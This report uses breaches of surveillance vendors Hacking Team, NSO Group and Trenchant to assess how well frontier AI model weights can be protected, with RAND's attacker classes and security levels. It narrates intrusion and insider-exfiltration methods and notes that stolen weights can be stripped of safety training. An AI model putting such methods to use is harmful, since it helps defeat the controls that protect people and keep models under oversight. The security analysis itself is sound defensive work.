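# What breaches of surveillance technology vendors teach about securing frontier model weights

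## What is being protected, who sells hacking tools, and how security is rated

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models mostly keep their weights secret. Surveillance vendors, which sell governments tools for breaking into phones and computers, similarly need to keep secret the code these tools use to break in. Several vendors have lost that code to outside hackers or their own staff, and these losses are evidence about how safe frontier model weights are likely to be.

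### Weights, and what a thief gains

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. *Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, uses the word for every parameter that a model learns from its training data. The weights are stored as ordinary files. RAND put the size of frontier models at terabytes in 2024 and expected it to grow.

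Nearly everything costly about a model ends up in those files. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and data and research cost extra. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, still needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

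Developers control what people do with a model mainly by training it to refuse certain requests and by running it on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting AI systems, pointed out in the conference talk *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what. The developer also cannot monitor the stolen copy, because requests to it do not reach the developer's servers. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, makes the same point about models whose weights anyone may download. It also notes that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take down a copy has some chance of working. Such a demand would be little help against a state with its own data centres.

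*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the know-how behind a model as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights are discrete files that a company can keep in a few guarded places. But a stolen training method is useful only to a laboratory with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while stolen weights work as they are.

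Governments already treat the strongest models as dual-use, meaning useful for attack as well as ordinary work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

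The clearest sign of foreign demand is distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, which copies capability without taking the weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that drew billions of tokens from American models starting in late 2024 or earlier, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Companies that work this hard for a partial copy would presumably value the full model. The developers seem to expect such interest. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, a security firm, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

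For criminals, the case rests more on inference. A model without safeguards would help with fraud and break-ins, and a thief could sell a copy to a state or hold its owner to ransom. Models can also find zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Thiergart mentioned one found in the core of the Linux operating system with OpenAI's o3, a model that others have long since surpassed. Criminals have an obvious use for such flaws, as do surveillance vendors, whose whole product depends on them.

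### What surveillance vendors hold, and who buys it

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. On a modern phone, one exploit is rarely enough, because the phone runs each app in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps the app away from other apps' data. Vendors therefore link several exploits into an exploit chain, which Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) describes step by step. The first exploit usually runs the attacker's code on the phone, for instance inside the web browser. Another breaks out of the sandbox, and a last one raises the attacker's privileges to "root", the highest level, which gives access to everything on the device. A chain often uses three or four different zero-days. Some chains require the target to tap a link; those that require no action from the target are called "zero-click".

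The attacker then installs the spyware itself, called the implant. It runs unseen in the background, gathers messages, browsing history and location, and can turn on the microphone. It sends what it collects to servers the attacker controls.

Vendors sell all this as a package. In August 2022, a commercial offer from Intellexa, an alliance of surveillance firms that Tal Dilian founded in 2019, appeared on a cybercrime forum. For a single price, the customer would get the ability to infect up to ten Android phones and iPhones at a time, a system for sorting the data, a maintenance plan and staff training. Vendors also have to guard documents like this offer, and a leaked customer list can do damage even if no code leaks with it. Google believes that Intellexa sold its tools to at least eight governments, including those of Egypt, Greece and Indonesia, and has seen such tools used against journalists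 and opposition politicians.

The people who know a vendor's secrets do not all work for the vendor. Google describes a trade with four groups in it:

- independent researchers, who find flaws and write exploits;
- exploit brokers, who buy exploits and resell them;
- the vendors, who build the finished product, partly from what they buy in;
- government customers, who choose the targets and run the spyware.

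Google tracks about 40 surveillance vendors. NSO Group of Israel, the best known, develops both its Pegasus spyware and the exploits that deliver it. Variston of Spain supplied an exploitation framework that a partner company combined with its own spyware. In such an arrangement, a zero-day may have passed from a researcher to a broker and then through two firms before any government used it, and each of these earlier holders could have kept a copy.

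These companies let governments buy hacking tools they could never have built, and by Google's count they have become the leading known users of zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, lists 90 flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Google could link 42 of them to a user. Of those, 18 were definitely or probably used by surveillance vendors (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*) and nine by financially motivated groups. It was the first year in which vendors outranked traditional state espionage groups. That ranking is uncertain, because more than half of the 90 have no known user and vendors have been getting better at hiding their work.

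### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that would bring a thief closer to the weights. They included a technique if it had been used in a real-world attack, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most experts thought it likely to emerge.

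| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks the latest patches; using zero-days |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hidden backdoors; flaws in encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings; extra, less secure copies |
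| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation; tampering with machine-learning software |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading a machine's stray electronic signals |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device; armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

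Only five of the 38 are specific to AI. The other 33 would apply to almost any company with a secret on its computers, including a surveillance vendor, which is a large part of why the vendors' experience is relevant to securing model weights.

An attacker usually combines several vectors and needs only one combination to work. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company can spend heavily on securing its network and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine or an employee who takes a bribe.

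### Attacker classes and security levels

Not every attacker can use every vector, so RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), roughly the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each security level (SL) should stop the attacker class of the same number. The resources in the table are upper bounds, and the last column follows RAND's definitions.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Who this covers | What a system at the matching level does |
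|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2: "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
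| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions |

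SL3 is meant to defend against criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 against the standard operations of capable states, and SL5 against those states' top-priority operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run the kind of operation SL4 covers more than 100 times a year. A company at SL3 has no assurance against such operations. Security reviewers place OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

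Insiders, people whose jobs give them access to the asset or its systems, are hard to place on a scale based on attackers' resources. RAND groups them with the syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An employee who steals alone belongs to OC3, but one paid by a foreign intelligence service is part of a state operation, with its planning and technical help. Protection that would stop the lone employee may well fail against the one with state support.

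The budgets can also understate how strong an operation is. In RAND's example, it might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser, but an agency that already has one can use it again for very little.

RAND wrote in a 2024 report that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

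All of these levels rest on expert judgement about which measures would stop which attackers. RAND offers them as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Records of actual break-ins can help narrow such disagreements, but they understate what well-resourced states can do, because the public never hears of the vast majority of these states' attacks, according to several national security experts RAND consulted.

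### Why vendors make a useful comparison

Surveillance vendors and AI developers are businesses that have to recruit quickly, serve customers and keep up with competitors while protecting hacking tools or model weights. Intelligence agencies have guarded hacking tools for decades, but they can vet staff for months and order them to accept inconvenience. Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies will spend too little on security: they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise, and a company that spends heavily alone falls behind its rivals. Both reasons also apply to surveillance vendors. When a vendor's exploits get out, much of the harm falls on phone owners.

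Hacking tools and model weights are both files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals, and the owner may not notice. Both are also dual-use. Vendors cite police work and counterterrorism as uses for their tools, but the same tools work equally well on a dissident's phone.

Both also attract attackers that most companies don't have to plan for. States steal from private firms to build better weapons. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which hackers with links to China took technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, that could help them find new zero-days. Stealing a vendor's finished exploits would save them the search. The vendors employ people who break into computers for a living, so ignorance of such attackers' methods is unlikely to explain their losses.

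## Hacking Team, 2015: one outsider takes everything

The Italian company Hacking Team, founded in 2003, was among the first to sell hacking software only to police forces and intelligence agencies. By 2015 it had customers in 41 countries, according to the article *Hacking Team Founder*. That July, a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including emails, contracts and the source code of its spyware. The breach is unusually well documented because the hacker later wrote a guide to it and a journalist obtained sealed court papers from the Italian investigation.

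### A competitor's breach the year before

Fisher had already stolen data from Hacking Team's main competitor, Gamma International, the UK-based maker of the FinFisher spyware. In August 2014 the parody Twitter account @GammaGroupPR began publishing Gamma's documents. ProPublica's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Used to Snoop on U.S. Computers* dates the account's first tweet to 2 August, also the latest date stamped on the files. Meister's *Gamma FinFisher hacked* quotes a Reddit post in which the hacker claimed to have "made off with 40GB of data" a couple of days earlier. In the post, the hacker also accused Gamma of knowingly selling to people who used its software against activists in Bahrain.

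Gamma lost nearly everything a vendor has to protect. The leak included all the software the company sold, with its documentation, and the entire customer support portal, including correspondence between customers and staff, according to Global Voices' *Massive Leak Opens New Investigation of FinFisher Surveillance Tools in Pakistan* (2014). It also included price lists and source code. Gamma refused to comment. The hacker published a guide to the attack, as iTnews' *How a lone hacker cracked Hacking Team* mentions, which let Gamma's competitors study the method.

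Hacking Team sold a similar product to similar customers, including Bahrain, and the hacker's complaint about Gamma also applied to it. The company had more than nine months between the Gamma leak and the first intrusion into its own network, but its managers' later statements to investigators suggest that they did little with that time. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* describes the court papers that contain these statements. Marco Valleri, the chief technology officer, said he realised after the attack that security had been "left in disarray in favor of the business needs of the company". Daniele Milan, the chief operations manager, said the company had not wanted so much security that it would slow down software development. He added that nobody had the job of keeping software up to date.

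### Six weeks inside the network

Fisher published the guide to the Hacking Team attack in April 2016. It starts with the methods Fisher rejected, which ITPro's *Anatomy of a hack* lists in order. The usual way into a company is spear phishing, an email written to trick a particular employee. Hacking Team sold governments help with this, so its staff would probably have recognised the attempt. Fisher also thought it unlikely that ordinary criminals had already infected a machine on the network and left a way in.

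That left the few systems that faced the internet: the website, the mail system and some network appliances, which are dedicated boxes that filter spam or let staff connect from outside. Fisher spent two weeks taking apart the software of one appliance before finding a flaw that gave full control of it. Fisher then prepared for about a week, because a crash might have led an employee to investigate. Fisher also built a hidden way back in, so that the exploit had to work only once and was less likely to be detected.

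The network was much less well defended inside than outside. Fisher found databases that required no password and contained audio and video that the company's spyware had recorded while staff were testing it. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team hacker explains how he did it* also lists backups that should not have been on that network. One of them, a copy of the email server, contained an administrator's password. Fisher used it to obtain other employees' passwords and finally control of the company's main Windows network. Because every further step risked discovery, Fisher took the emails first to avoid leaving with nothing.

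The source code was harder to reach because Hacking Team kept it on a separate, isolated network, so Fisher watched the people who had access to it. According to Motherboard, which saw the guide before publication, Fisher recorded a system administrator's keystrokes, collected his passwords and used them to get the code.

The court papers give dates for these events. Fisher broke in on 22 May 2015. On 6 June, Fisher got into the computers of the company's two system administrators and copied 290 gigabytes, most of the eventual total. Fisher reached the development network, which held the source code, on 21 June and took the code on 4 July. The next day, a message with a link to the files appeared on Hacking Team's Twitter account. The company had noticed nothing in the 44 days since the break-in and learned of the theft from that message.

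According to the papers, the administrators had installed a "bridge" between the office network and the isolated development network. People who worked there said the administrators did this because they did not want to walk to another floor whenever the development machines needed attention. One former employee told Motherboard that Fisher would never have reached the development network without the bridge. The same person blamed the administrators for most of what happened and said Fisher had caught one of them playing *World of Warcraft* and other video games.

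### How far to trust the hacker's account

Fisher had reasons to make the attack look easy. The guide is also a political manifesto that calls on readers to carry out their own attacks, and its best-known line is that 100 hours of work can undo years of work by a multimillion-dollar company. A story of luck, or of many helpers, would have made that call less persuasive. When the guide appeared, Motherboard warned that nobody could verify all its details, since neither the company nor the Italian authorities had disclosed anything.

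The court papers, which became public two years later, support most of Fisher's account. Fisher claimed to have spent six weeks inside the network, and the investigators' dates indicate just over six. In both versions, the hacker entered through a device at the edge of the network, targeted the administrators, and finally took the source code from a separate network. The leaked files prove what Fisher copied.

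Accounts differ on how Fisher first got in. Fisher described a zero-day and in April 2016 declined to name the product because the flaw was still open. According to the court papers, the entry point was instead an out-of-date firewall and virtual private network (the system staff use to connect from outside). Former employees said the administrators had already installed a newer firewall, but the old one stayed on for one remaining user. One of them said the founder and chief executive, David Vincenzetti, "couldn't be bothered to install a software update".

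Both versions could be true, since an old device can also have an undiscovered flaw. If Fisher was right about the flaw, no available update would have fixed it. Either way, switching off the device, which only one person still used, would have closed this route. The former employees spoke anonymously and were assigning blame, so their explanation needs as much caution as Fisher's.

Fisher is the only source for the 100-hour figure, which probably excludes some of the work. Motherboard took it to mean the time spent moving around the network and collecting the data. Two weeks on the appliance and one on the tools would add about 120 hours if Fisher worked on them full time. The total would then be around 220 hours, still less than six weeks of one person's working time.

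The investigations also did not settle whether Fisher was a single hacker or an organisation, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*. Investigators wrote of "an organization" that had used its methods of evasion "scientifically and maniacally", but they were referring to the care taken to stay anonymous, which one careful person can manage. No published evidence points to a second participant.

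### Criminals had the exploits within days

Along with the spyware, the files contained working exploits for unpatched flaws. Three of the flaws were in Adobe's Flash Player, which many browsers then used to show video and animation. Anyone could download the files, and the first to take advantage of them were the operators of exploit kits, ready-made packages that criminals use to attack the browsers of people who visit a web page.

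Patricia (2015), in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*, used detections by the security company F-Secure to follow the first flaw. Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015) recorded when each kit picked up the second. Together they give this sequence:

| July 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fisher publishes the files |
| 6 | F-Secure's detections of Flash attacks start to rise |
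| 7 | Adobe issues a warning about the first flaw |
| 8 | Adobe releases a patch for it |
| 10 | A second Flash flaw from the files becomes known |
| 11 | The Angler exploit kit uses the second flaw |
| 13 to 15 | The Neutrino, RIG and Magnitude kits follow, one each day |

The rise on 6 July may reflect use of the leaked flaw, but F-Secure was counting all Flash attacks. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day*, published before the patch, provides firmer evidence. Several kits already contained the first flaw, so criminals needed at most three days to adopt it. One kit was using it to spread CryptoWall 3.0, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. F-Secure's figures began to fall about two days after the patch, then jumped again when Angler's operators added the second flaw, which had no patch yet.

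Spies used the leaked exploits as quickly as criminals did. A group known as Wekby or APT18, which researchers believe is Chinese, sent emails titled "Important: Flash update" just as Adobe was preparing the real one, SecurityWeek reported. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the first flaw being used in another attack, which resembled earlier work by a different espionage group, APT3. Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, concluded that an unknown party had built at least two tools for producing attacks from the leaked code and had shared them with several espionage operators, probably in China. Groups that received these tools did not have to understand the exploit or search the leaked files.

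Fisher expressed no regret when asked about this in 2018, and said that the danger came from "all the government hacking tools that are still secret". Some evidence supports that view. Someone had used the first Flash exploit against people in Korea and Japan before the leak, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacking Team’s Flash Player Zero-Day Spotted in Attacks Prior to Breach*. The attacker's code resembled the leaked code, so the attacker apparently had access to Hacking Team's products. Adobe couldn't fix the flaw until it knew about it, and publication led to a patch within three days. But publication also gave the exploit to criminals, who attacked the general public and locked the files of people with no connection to Hacking Team.

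### The search for a culprit

Hacking Team first tried to contain the damage by telling its customers to stop using its software immediately. It sent the message from outside its own email system, which the hacker could allegedly still read. Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015) also describes a failed attempt to knock some of the sites hosting the files offline with a flood of traffic, which only led more people to share the files. About 80% of the spyware's source code was now public, by De Tomas Colatin's account, and both security companies and the people it was meant to spy on could study it.

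A company spokesperson suggested within days that sophisticated criminals or a government had done it, but Vincenzetti pressed charges against five former employees, who he said had left and then plotted to destroy the company. He had suspected insiders before the breach. By 13 May 2015, nine days before Fisher broke in, the company had hired private investigators to find out whether two former employees had stolen its secrets. Hacking Team was therefore spending money on the threat from its own people while an old device at the edge of its network was open to anyone who could find the flaw.

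In July 2018 an Italian judge closed the investigation into the five and called Vincenzetti's theory "completely groundless". She also concluded that, the day after the attack, someone inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of Reaqta, a company run by Alberto Pelliccione, one of the five, apparently to leave traces that would incriminate him. Guido Landi, another of the five, had already told the Associated Press that he was "still baffled it took 2 years" for prosecutors to ask the judge to drop the case (*Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case*, carried by Fox Business).

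Investigators never identified Fisher, who had hidden the connections behind anonymising services and rented servers with bitcoin. Bitcoin payments are fairly easy to trace, but these coins were stolen, and the trail led to an American who denied any involvement. That may be why the case depended on help from abroad. *Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case* (Satter, 2017) cites a report in *Corriere della Sera*, which named no source, that important evidence from the United States had never arrived. The prospect of punishment, which is supposed to deter attackers, was weak here even though the victim sold surveillance technology to the police and the investigation lasted three years.

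The breach was disastrous for Hacking Team, but it did not remove the company's expertise from the market. Fisher had hoped that the leak would put the company out of business, but it was still operating eight months later. Italy's government revoked its global export licence in 2016, a serious loss for a firm with customers in dozens of countries, and the founder eventually declared the company dead. The business continued as Memento Labs. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, later identified a new Memento Labs spyware called Dante, which had gone undetected for years after the name change.

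### An attacker far below a state

Fisher fits well into RAND's class OC2, the lone professional with several weeks and a small budget. The hacker spent about three weeks preparing and six weeks inside the network, evidently much of it part time, and relied largely on freely available tools. Nobody has published what the operation cost. RAND defines its classes by resources and treats their names only as examples, so Fisher can belong to "professional opportunistic efforts" despite having chosen this company for political reasons. If Fisher was a small group, the attack might belong in OC3, with the criminal syndicates, but it would still be far below what an intelligence agency can do.

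RAND's classes are cumulative, so attackers in every higher class can do whatever an OC2 attacker can. Hacking Team was therefore exposed to every competent intelligence service that wanted its exploits. A service that copied them would have had no reason to announce it, and a company that missed 290 gigabytes leaving in a day would probably have missed a quieter theft, so the absence of any other known theft is weak evidence that none took place. The attacks in Korea and Japan do not prove that another theft took place, because a paying customer could have carried them out.

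Fisher's techniques were ordinary, apart from the zero-day. At least five of RAND's 38 attack vectors appear in the case: a zero-day, wrong settings (the databases without passwords), less secure copies of sensitive data (the misplaced backups), the use of one stolen password to gain wider access, and a less secure alternative way in (the bridge). All five are digital attacks, and the experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about how feasible such attacks are. The case therefore supports the least disputed part of RAND's scale but does little to settle the argument over what would stop a state.

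The breach shows how misleading a description of a company's defences can be. An assessor working from a network diagram would have given Hacking Team credit for exposing few systems to the internet and keeping its source code on an isolated network. Both measures were real, and the first delayed Fisher by two weeks. The second failed because the administrators had made a shortcut for their own convenience. An AI developer that keeps its weights on a separate network relies on the same kind of barrier, and whether it holds depends on exceptions that staff may not have written down.

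One successful attack does not prove that most attackers of the same class would have beaten the company. But there are many such attackers, and RAND notes that its feasibility scores are for a single operation, so the chance that at least one attacker succeeds rises with the number who try. If a defence stops each lone hacker with 95% probability, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

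The number of people who can make a serious attempt is probably growing. In 2015 the hard part was finding the flaw in the appliance, which took Fisher two weeks and required a skill that few people had. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI systems available in April 2026 made offensive hacking much more accessible than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance had not improved participants' results by a statistically significant margin, and participants who had it almost never solved the harder tasks. A lone attacker with such agents can do more than Fisher could on the same budget, so a company now needs better defences against people like him than it did in 2015.

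## NSO Group and Trenchant: staff who took the product to sell it

An outsider stole from Hacking Team, though its founder blamed former staff. At two other vendors, NSO Group in Israel and Trenchant in the United States, the thief was an employee. Both employees copied the product onto an external drive and looked for a buyer. Police arrested the NSO employee, who had been there less than six months, before he made any money from the theft. The Trenchant employee sold its tools for three years and became its general manager during that time.

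### An afternoon of copying at NSO

Israel's State Attorney's Office set out the NSO case in a censored Hebrew indictment, *כתב אישום* (2018). The indictment omits the employee's name, but Ynetnews' *Name of former NSO employee charged with intellectual property theft revealed* identifies him as Yechiel Isakov, then 38. The indictment gives only the prosecution's account, but Isakov later pleaded guilty to the theft and the attempted sale, so those core allegations are not in dispute.

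Isakov joined NSO on 5 November 2017 as a senior programmer on its automation team. He wrote programs that ran and tested the company's products automatically, and he fixed faults in them. For this work, NSO gave him access to the servers that held its tools and their source code. According to the prosecutors, he did not directly need some of this material for his job. He could open it because NSO gave his whole team the same set of permissions.

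When Isakov started, NSO told him not to take information out of the building or connect storage devices without approval. It enforced the second rule with McAfee Data Loss Prevention, a program on its computers that blocked external drives. On 12 February 2018 he searched the internet for ways to disrupt the program, then got around it. The next morning he plugged in his own hard drive.

Isakov did the copying after a bad performance review, as news reports including SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSO Employee Accused of Stealing Spyware Source Code* describe, but he had disabled the block nearly eleven weeks before the review. The prosecutors do not explain why, or allege that he copied anything in February. He may have been planning a theft, or he may have found the block a nuisance, as Hacking Team's administrators did with their isolated network. Either way, NSO apparently did not know that an employee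 had a working way around its main barrier.

At about 11:30 on 29 April, Isakov's manager told him that the company was unhappy with his work and summoned him to a hearing on 2 May, the step before dismissal. Isakov went back to his desk with his access intact. At about 13:26 he connected the drive, and he copied files until about 18:45. He left with the source code of three products, finished versions of two of them, and other company data. The censor removed the products' names, but Cox's *NSO Group Employee Allegedly Stole Company's Powerful Spyware for Personal Profit* identified the stolen spyware as Pegasus. Prosecutors valued the material at hundreds of millions of dollars.

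### The buyer who alerted the company

Isakov hid the drive under his mattress. He seems to have had no idea who might want its contents, and he searched Google on 12 May and again on 27 May for how to trade in such tools and whom to approach. On 28 May he used an anonymous email service to write to a possible buyer, whose identity the censor also removed. On 2 June he offered everything for $50 million in hard-to-trace cryptocurrencies. He claimed to be part of a hacker group that had broken into NSO's systems.

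The recipient grew suspicious and told NSO. With the company's agreement, he asked for more details, and Isakov sent an extensive description of the tools and their versions. The recipient wrote again to discuss an exclusive sale. Police arrested Isakov on 5 June.

NSO said afterwards that it had identified the theft "within a very short time" (Ganon and Ravet, 2018, *Former Employee of Israeli Surveillance Company Indicted for Attempt to Sell Spyware*). Ganon and Ravet date the arrest to 6 May, a week after the copying, which would make the statement more plausible. But the indictment dates it to 5 June, by which time the code had been outside the company for 37 days. Isakov sent his first email on the 29th day, and nothing in the published indictment suggests that NSO had noticed anything by then. NSO reacted quickly to a tip, but its own safeguards had missed both the disabled program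 and more than five hours of copying.

The company also said that no material had reached a third party, and investigators agreed. But Globes' *Fired employee tried to sell Israeli spy software for $50m* points out that Isakov could easily have sent a copy to someone else over the internet, and says the case ended without damage "only by a miracle".

Prosecutors argued that a sale could have destroyed NSO, because the company would have lost control of the intellectual property behind its profits. They also charged Isakov with attempting to damage property in a way that could harm state security, and with marketing defence products without a licence. They dropped both charges in a plea bargain, CTech's *Former NSO Employee Pleads Guilty to Stealing and Attempting to Sell Spyware* reports, and the Tel Aviv District Court sentenced him to five years in prison.

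### Eight tools from an isolated network

Trenchant belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris, which formed it from two small firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, after buying them in 2018. Azimuth had built the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, published in the security newsletter Zero Day, gives the fullest account of the theft at Trenchant, drawing on court filings.

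Peter Williams, an Australian, came to the company from his country's signals intelligence agency, the equivalent of the American NSA. According to Lawfare, he worked there from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. One of his jobs there was to help examine security products for hidden flaws before the government used them on classified networks. He reportedly joined Linchpin Labs in 2016 and moved to Trenchant's Washington office in 2023. By the time he became general manager in October 2024, he had been selling the company's tools for more than two years.

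Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams had legitimate access, so he did not need a shortcut like the bridge at Hacking Team. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, he downloaded code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent it to the buyer through encrypted channels. His "super user" rights also let him see the network's activity and logs.

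The buyer was Operation Zero, an exploit broker in St Petersburg that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams approached the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. Prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the highest rates on the open market. He signed a separate contract for each of eight tools. The court papers list the tools as Items 1 to 8 and do not identify the software they attack.

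Under the contracts, Operation Zero made an initial payment once it had confirmed that a tool worked, and promised more if the tool kept working or if Williams supplied updates. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The first tool had an initial price of $240,000. In December 2023 Williams agreed to sell another for $2 million, in line with a bounty Operation Zero had advertised that September. In June 2025 he sold the eighth tool for $500,000, payable in three instalments.

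These terms explain why reports of the case give two very different sums. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, but Williams received about $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). Much of the rest depended on later support. An exploit can stop working when the software maker fixes the flaw, so the broker had reason to want a supplier who still worked where someone could repair the exploit.

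### An inquiry under the thief's supervision

In October 2024, the month of Williams's promotion, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a seller abroad was offering a component of one of its products. It opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it.

The inquiry found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet, but it found no other compromise of the secure network. In November, Trenchant gave its findings to the FBI, which had already begun its own investigation.

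In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to the London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. When he arrived, Williams told him over a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant took his electronic devices and later fired him. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. The developer, who told his story to TechCrunch, said that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits.

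SecurityWeek writes that Williams reportedly blamed the developer for the leak. Prosecutors accused him only of standing by while the company blamed another man for what Williams had done. The court documents do not address whether he steered the inquiry towards the developer. It is also unclear whether the tools he sold included any for Chrome. But he could benefit without framing anyone, because as the supervisor he was unlikely to become a suspect, and the dismissal gave his colleagues an explanation for the leak.

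The FBI interviewed Williams on 2 July 2025. When asked how someone could have taken the code without setting off an alarm, he suggested that a person with access to the secure network had downloaded it to a phone or an external drive. He later admitted that he had taken it this way. Days before the interview, he had sent the eighth tool to Operation Zero and closed on a $1.5 million house with a $300,000 down payment.

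At a second interview, on 6 August, agents questioned him for about an hour before showing him receipts for cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence that he had used the anonymous email accounts. He confessed. Prosecutors said his dealings with the broker had continued after the first interview. The published dates suggest they meant payment, since he had delivered the last known tool in June and moved the first instalment into his bank account in August.

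The reappearance of the tools he had sold, then, exposed Williams. Nobody has explained publicly how the FBI learned of the foreign broker or obtained the contracts. Williams himself had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He therefore knew that his buyer, or someone further down the chain, was passing the tools on, but he went on to sell at least one more.

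### The sentence, the loss and the sanctions

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He admitted stealing at least eight exploit components that Trenchant meant only for the American government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, the house, watches and jewellery.

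The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million, which Williams admitted. The figure seems to come from Williams, who told FBI agents that two of the eight tools, Items 1 and 3, were worth about that much. It could be too low because it leaves out the other six tools, or too high because Trenchant kept its own copies and could go on selling them for as long as they worked. The company submitted its evidence under seal. Zero Day reported in May 2026 that the court had ordered Williams to pay $11.3 million in restitution, less than a third of what prosecutors had wanted.

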